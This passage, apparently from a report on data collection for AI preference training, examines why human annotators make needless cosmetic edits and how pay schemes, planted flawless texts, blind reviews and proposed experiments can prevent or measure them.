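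No published experiment appears to have compared these treatments on cosmetic edits. Movva and colleagues showed that changing a few labels can have a large effect. When they reversed 1,000 votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). But reversing the label on a cosmetic edit would only teach the model the opposite preference, which is just as pointless.

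An answer that contains both a correction and a needless change requires a different treatment. Jeong and colleagues undid the unsuitable changes in mixed edits and kept the others. In the pasta example, the developer would keep "lower" and restore "needs more", leaving a pair that differs only in the correction. Someone should then read the restored text, because one edit may depend on another. If the developer restores "noodles" but leaves "cooks", the preferred answer will contain a grammatical error that neither the model nor the annotator made.

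## How can data collection be designed to prevent or measure cosmetic edits?

A developer who finds cosmetic edits in stored data has already paid for them. During data collection, a developer can change what annotators gain from making such edits and plant texts to measure how often they make them.

### Splitting an edit between several people

Bernstein and colleagues designed a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify to control both the Lazy Turkers, who changed too little, and the Eager Beavers, who changed too much. When Soylent shortened a paragraph, the procedure had these stages:

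1. **Find.** Six to ten workers each marked at least one passage that could be shorter. The software kept any passage that at least 20% of them had marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrote the passage. They could read the whole paragraph but could edit only the part in question.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers saw the rewrites in random order and flagged any that had serious language errors or changed the meaning. A majority vote removed the bad ones. Nobody who had written a rewrite for that paragraph could vote.

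A worker who must both find and fix a problem has a reason to choose the easiest one. The Find stage removes that reason, because pointing out a hard problem takes no more work than pointing out an easy one. NVIDIA got the same advantage in HelpSteer3 by using separate groups of commenters and editors. The Fix stage stops workers from choosing where to edit, so they can't correct one misspelling and ignore everything else, or rework a sentence that nobody complained about. The Verify stage stops editors from approving their own work, so their attachment to an edit can't affect whether it is approved.

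Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreading version on five texts with 49 errors. It flagged 33 errors and fixed 29, while Microsoft Word's grammar checker found 15. The four errors it flagged but didn't fix were each in a passage with a more obvious error, so workers could still fix the easy error and stop. In the shortening test, the Verify stage removed 19 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites and 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, which lowered the ungrammatical share from 29% to 20%.

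Workers in the Verify stage were looking for serious faults, so they would probably have let a harmless synonym through. They also saw each change marked in colour. To catch cosmetic edits, a developer could include the unedited original among the versions without identifying it.

A more basic weakness is that every worker in the Find stage had to mark something. Suppose ten workers read a flawless paragraph of 20 phrases and each marks one at random. At least two will mark the same phrase 93% of the time, and two marks are enough to send a phrase on for editing. If workers could answer "nothing to fix" and eight of the ten did, the other two would mark the same phrase only 5% of the time.

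Shortening a paragraph with Soylent cost $1.41 on average, with 55 cents spent on finding passages, 48 on rewriting them and 38 on checking the rewrites. Proofreading cost $3.40 because the researchers had chosen paragraphs with many errors. The trained writers who edited the LAMP corpus earned $4 per paragraph. The texts and years differ, but a crowd is evidently not always much cheaper than one skilled editor. The 2015 version of the Soylent paper also acknowledges that the procedure makes large changes difficult and may frustrate experts.

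### Paying for "no change needed"

The simplest remedy for cosmetic edits is to give annotators a button for marking an answer as needing no change, and to pay them as much for that as for an edit. The developer also has to review edited and untouched answers equally strictly, and annotators have to believe that it does, because equal pay isn't enough if reviewers still reject untouched answers more often.

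Annotators also need another way to prove that they read the answer. Bernstein and colleagues describe how Kittur and colleagues made careless workers read an article by asking questions with checkable answers, such as how many sections it had. An annotator who can prove they read the pasta answer by stating the cause it gives for the longer cooking time has less reason to swap in a synonym. Such questions are weaker proof now that a chatbot can answer them for the annotator.

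The obvious objection is that lazy annotators will press the button every time. To prevent this, the developer can plant answers that contain a known mistake and penalise annotators who call them fine. Suppose that checking an answer takes 45 cents' worth of time, that one answer in ten contains a planted mistake, and that a careful annotator catches three-quarters of these. Someone who never reads misses all of them. Per answer, the careful annotator therefore avoids 0.075 penalties, and the penalty must exceed

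$$\frac{\$0.45}{0.1 \times 0.75} = \$6$$

to make reading worthwhile. At that level, the careful annotator still loses 15 cents per answer on average for honest oversights, so the basic pay has to rise by about that much to be fair. Planting mistakes in one answer in five would halve the necessary penalty, but the developer would then spend twice as much on answers that are useful only as tests.

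### Reasons and second opinions

A developer can also discourage pointless edits by asking for a reason for each change. In the earlier example, leaving a good answer alone was expected to cost 30 cents, and swapping a synonym cost 17. If typing a reason takes 15 cents' worth of time, the swap costs 32 cents, so it is no longer worthwhile.

But the same requirement makes a real correction more expensive. Correcting the faulty answer would now cost 72 cents instead of 57, while leaving it alone would still cost 60, so the annotator would leave the mistake in. The annotator would correct it only if the risk of rejection for leaving a mistake in rose by more than 14 percentage points, instead of the 10 in the original example.

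Having annotators pick a reason for each edit from a short menu takes less time than having them write an explanation, but it also discourages fewer needless edits. The menu should include "correct, but I prefer this wording". Without that option, an annotator who makes an edit out of personal preference has to report a fault, as the LAMP writers did when they assigned every edit to a category of error. Annotators will choose this option honestly only if it doesn't reduce their pay.

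Someone other than the editor should then check the result, preferably by the blind comparison described for stored pairs. The check has to cover the original too, because an edited version with no errors may be no better than the original. Sarti and colleagues therefore had a sample of both the machine translations and the edited versions assessed for quality.

The person checking should choose between versions without being able to edit them. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 17 professional reviewers revised English–Czech translations, most of which other professionals had already edited. The researchers told the reviewers to fix only true errors and ignore personal preferences, and also slipped in some unedited human and machine translations. They compared the texts before and after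 review using ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reviewers changed the unedited human translation more (a similarity of 0.87) than the unedited machine translation (0.92), although they reported more serious errors in the machine translation. How much they changed was therefore a poor guide to how much they thought was wrong. Reviewers who can edit may add needless changes of their own.

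### By the task, by the hour or by the edit

Translation companies have tried several ways of paying for post-editing, each of which can distort the work. *Will Pricing Models for Language Services Change?* (Stroman, 2025) cites a 2024 industry survey in which 87% of language companies still priced by the word. Per-word rates, like fixed payments per task, pay the same however much an editor changes. Every extra minute therefore lowers the editor's hourly earnings, which encourages under-editing. *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (2024) describes a focus group of eight translation companies in which one participant said that translators paid for speed "don't research any more" when they meet an unknown term.

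Editors paid by the hour have no reason to hurry, but they earn more by working slowly. An editor who bills an hour for reading a good text may also want to make some changes to justify the charge. The companies in the focus group liked hourly pay least, because clients can't tell in advance what a job will cost.

The way software measures the hours can also encourage needless edits. Girletti and Lefer (2024) used MateCat, an online translation tool that records editing time, in a class on pricing. *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training* reports that the tool's clock doesn't count time spent reading a sentence that the editor leaves unchanged. An editor paid by that clock would earn nothing for thinking carefully about a sentence and deciding it was fine. Translated's *Fair Rate Policy* bases the company's post-editing rates on average editing times measured with the same tool.

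Paying by edit distance directly rewards changes. Twenty students in Girletti and Lefer's class corrected a French machine translation of a 196-word product description, then calculated what they would have earned under each payment method at rates the teacher had set. The table applies those rates to different amounts of editing.

| Share of the text changed | Per word | By the hour (15 minutes' work) | By edit rate |
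|---|---|---|---|
| None | €15.68 | €7.50 | €1.96 |
| 1% (2 words) | €15.68 | €7.50 | €7.84 |
| 26% (51 words) | €15.68 | €7.50 | €15.68 |
| 75% (147 words) | €15.68 | €7.50 | €19.60 |

Changing two words quadruples the fee for an otherwise untouched text, and raising the edit rate from 25% to 26% doubles it again. Paying in proportion to the edit rate would avoid these jumps but could still reward cosmetic edits more than factual corrections. In the pasta sentence, changing "needs more time" to "takes longer" would earn about three times as much as correcting the false statement about boiling.

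The trade association GALA warns in its *Guidelines for Dealing with Compensation Models* that paying only by edit distance gives post-editors a conflict of interest, because they should leave good wording alone but are paid more if they change it. A participant in the focus group feared that dishonest translators might "over-edit to get the right numbers". Of the four companies in the group that used this method, three applied it only with some clients and not with their translators. Girletti and Lefer's students also named over-editing as an ethical problem, and none of the 15 who answered wanted to be paid this way after calculating their earnings.

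These are opinions about what translators would do. None of these publications compares how much people edit under different kinds of pay. The students had finished editing before the class on pricing, so the class couldn't have affected their edits.

A sensible compromise is to pay annotators a fixed amount based on the length of the answer, plus a bonus for accuracy on texts where the developer knows the right response. Leaving a good text unchanged should count as a correct response. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly studies simple contracts that link annotators' pay to the measured quality of their work.

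### Planting texts that need no change

Crowdsourcing companies often hide items with known answers, called gold questions, among ordinary tasks. The 2015 Soylent paper notes that these are less useful for open-ended work, where many answers can be right. Using a flawless text as a gold question avoids this problem because the expected response is to leave it unchanged.

To find such texts, a developer can have several experts independently check real model answers for faults, and keep only the answers in which none of them finds any. Suppose that one answer in five contains a fault and each expert misses a quarter of faults. An answer that three experts pass then has about a 0.4% chance of still being faulty. The real figure will be higher, because experts tend to overlook the same subtle faults. The developer should therefore have someone reread any planted text that many annotators change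 in the same place.

If an annotator edits 30 of 50 planted texts, the needless-edit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. Six edits in ten texts would give the same rate but an interval of 31% to 83%. If one answer in 20 is planted, an annotator has to complete 1,000 answers to see 50 planted texts. For most annotators, the developer will learn only whether the rate is very high or very low, but pooling the results can give a good estimate for the whole group.

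The rate also depends on the length of the texts. An annotator with a 5% chance of changing any given sentence will edit 23% of five-sentence texts and 64% of 20-sentence texts. Comparing annotators therefore requires texts of similar length. The developer still needs blind comparisons to learn how many of the needless edits are cosmetic.

Zouhar and colleagues came close to this method with the 15 professionals who did the first round of editing. They mixed existing human translations in with the machine translations, and the two looked the same on the screen. The editors also changed the human translations, but by less, with an average similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.75 for the machine translations. Nobody had certified the human translations as flawless, so some of the changes may have been necessary.

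### Will annotators recognise the planted texts?

If annotators can spot the planted texts, they may work carefully only on those, and the measured rate of cosmetic edits will be too low. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test items must look like the rest of the work and have answers that are known with certainty. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred items, because annotators can defeat a check with very few.

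Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of test item in an experiment with 90 people who ranked pairs of answers. One kind was easy to recognize because it included an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The other kind was disguised as an ordinary question, using pairs for which a reward model predicted the better answer with high confidence. The researchers compared people who got every test item right with those who missed at least one, and the gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger with the disguised items. The disguised items were therefore better at identifying careful annotators, though this doesn't establish that they made anyone more careful.

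A planted flawless text is harder to disguise than an ordinary pair because it stands out if most answers in the queue are poor. The developer can make it less noticeable by taking planted texts from the same model and the same kinds of question as the rest of the queue, and by including other good answers. The developer can also test the disguise afterwards by having experts examine a random sample of the ordinary answers as they were before editing. If annotators changed 40% of the ordinary answers that the experts judged flawless but only 15% of the planted ones, they probably recognised the planted texts.

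Letting annotators see some of the test items may help prevent cosmetic edits. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a task in which workers drew boxes around objects in images. They became less accurate and missed more objects as the images required more work. Of the standard remedies in that study, only visible test items with regular feedback improved quality. Feedback such as "this answer was already correct" might likewise teach annotators to leave good text alone. The developer would need a separate, hidden set of test items to measure whether it did.

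Adding test items also makes a bonus more predictable, but only slowly. Liu and colleagues analysed a contract that pays a bonus to annotators who pass a test. If diligent annotators can pass comfortably, they can relax a little and still pass. The company therefore has to set the pass mark close to the effort it wants, and some people who make that effort will fail by chance. In their model, the variance of the result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of test items, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially.

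### An experiment on signalling

Planted texts can measure how often annotators make needless edits, but not why. To test whether annotators make these edits to signal effort, a researcher could randomly assign them to four groups with the same texts, instructions and basic pay. In two groups, a reviewer may refuse to pay for any answer that looks careless, including an unedited one. In the other two, pay is guaranteed. In one group of each pair, the reviewer sees every change, while in the other the reviewer sees only the final text. Annotators must know the pay rule and what the reviewer will see before they start.

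A synonym can prove that somebody worked on an answer only if the reviewer can see the change. If signalling causes a third of the needless edits in the group with both visible changes and a risk of rejection, the rates might look like this:

| | Reviewer sees changes | Reviewer sees only the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Work may be rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Pay is guaranteed | 20% | 20% |

Taste, habit and literal reading of the instructions should produce about the same editing rate in every group. A risk of rejection might also make annotators read more carefully and suspect more faults, but that should raise both figures in the top row. If annotators edit more when their changes are visible, even with guaranteed pay, they may be protecting their reputation.

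For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% at the usual significance threshold, the number of independent texts in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

Texts edited by the same person aren't independent, because some people edit much more than others. If each annotator edits 20 planted texts and the correlation between one annotator's results is 0.2, the required number of texts increases by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8. Each group then needs about 1,400 texts, or 70 annotators. Recruiting more people is better than giving each person more texts, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of texts from one annotator provides no more information than five independent ones.

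These numbers are enough to compare two groups. The researcher needs more data to show that hiding the changes matters more when work can be rejected than when pay is guaranteed, because that means comparing one difference with another. With the rates in the table, each group would need about 2,600 texts, or 130 annotators.

Annotators should also receive faulty texts, both to make the task believable and to test whether guaranteed pay leads them to miss more mistakes. If each of the 520 annotators edits 20 flawless and 20 faulty texts at $2 per text, wages total $41,600, before the experts' fees. At the end, the researcher should ask annotators what they thought would happen to untouched work, because the experiment fails if they didn't believe what they were told. Everyone should eventually receive full pay, including those whose work the reviewer rejected.

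### Do editors overrate their own changes?

The same experiment could test for ownership. A week or two later, each editor would compare the original and edited versions of some of the texts they changed, in random order and without labels. Other readers would judge the same pairs. If editors chose the edited version 65% of the time and other readers chose it 50% of the time, the editors would have a preference that other readers don't share.

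That preference could come from taste, because editors choose wording they like, and some will also remember which version is theirs. To separate taste from ownership, the researcher could select edits that strangers preferred to the original about half the time. Half of a new group of annotators, chosen at random, would type the change into the text themselves, and the rest would only read both versions. Since neither group chose the wording, a stronger preference for the edit among those who typed it would show that making the edit affected their judgement. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take about 385 independent choices in each group.

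A null result would be harder to interpret, because people may feel that a change is theirs only if they thought of it. If so, having them type somebody else's words would remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

### Keeping useful preferences

A developer who penalizes every change to a planted flawless text may lose information about style, because annotators will stop making even the changes that readers would prefer. The developer should therefore give little weight to a few edits on planted texts and look more closely at annotators who edit them far more often than others who saw similar texts.

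Annotators could also mark an answer as correct and separately suggest another wording. If suggestions earned nothing, people paid by the task would rarely make them. If every suggestion earned a fee, annotators would have a reason to swap synonyms. Paying only for suggestions preferred by readers who don't know which version is the original would avoid both problems, provided that readers can call a tie. In the earlier example of three readers who each called a tie 60% of the time, a pointless change won at least two votes about 10% of the time. If winning at least two votes earned 10 cents, that change would earn an average of 1 cent for 5 cents' worth of work. A change that each reader had a 70% chance of preferring would earn an average of almost 8 cents.
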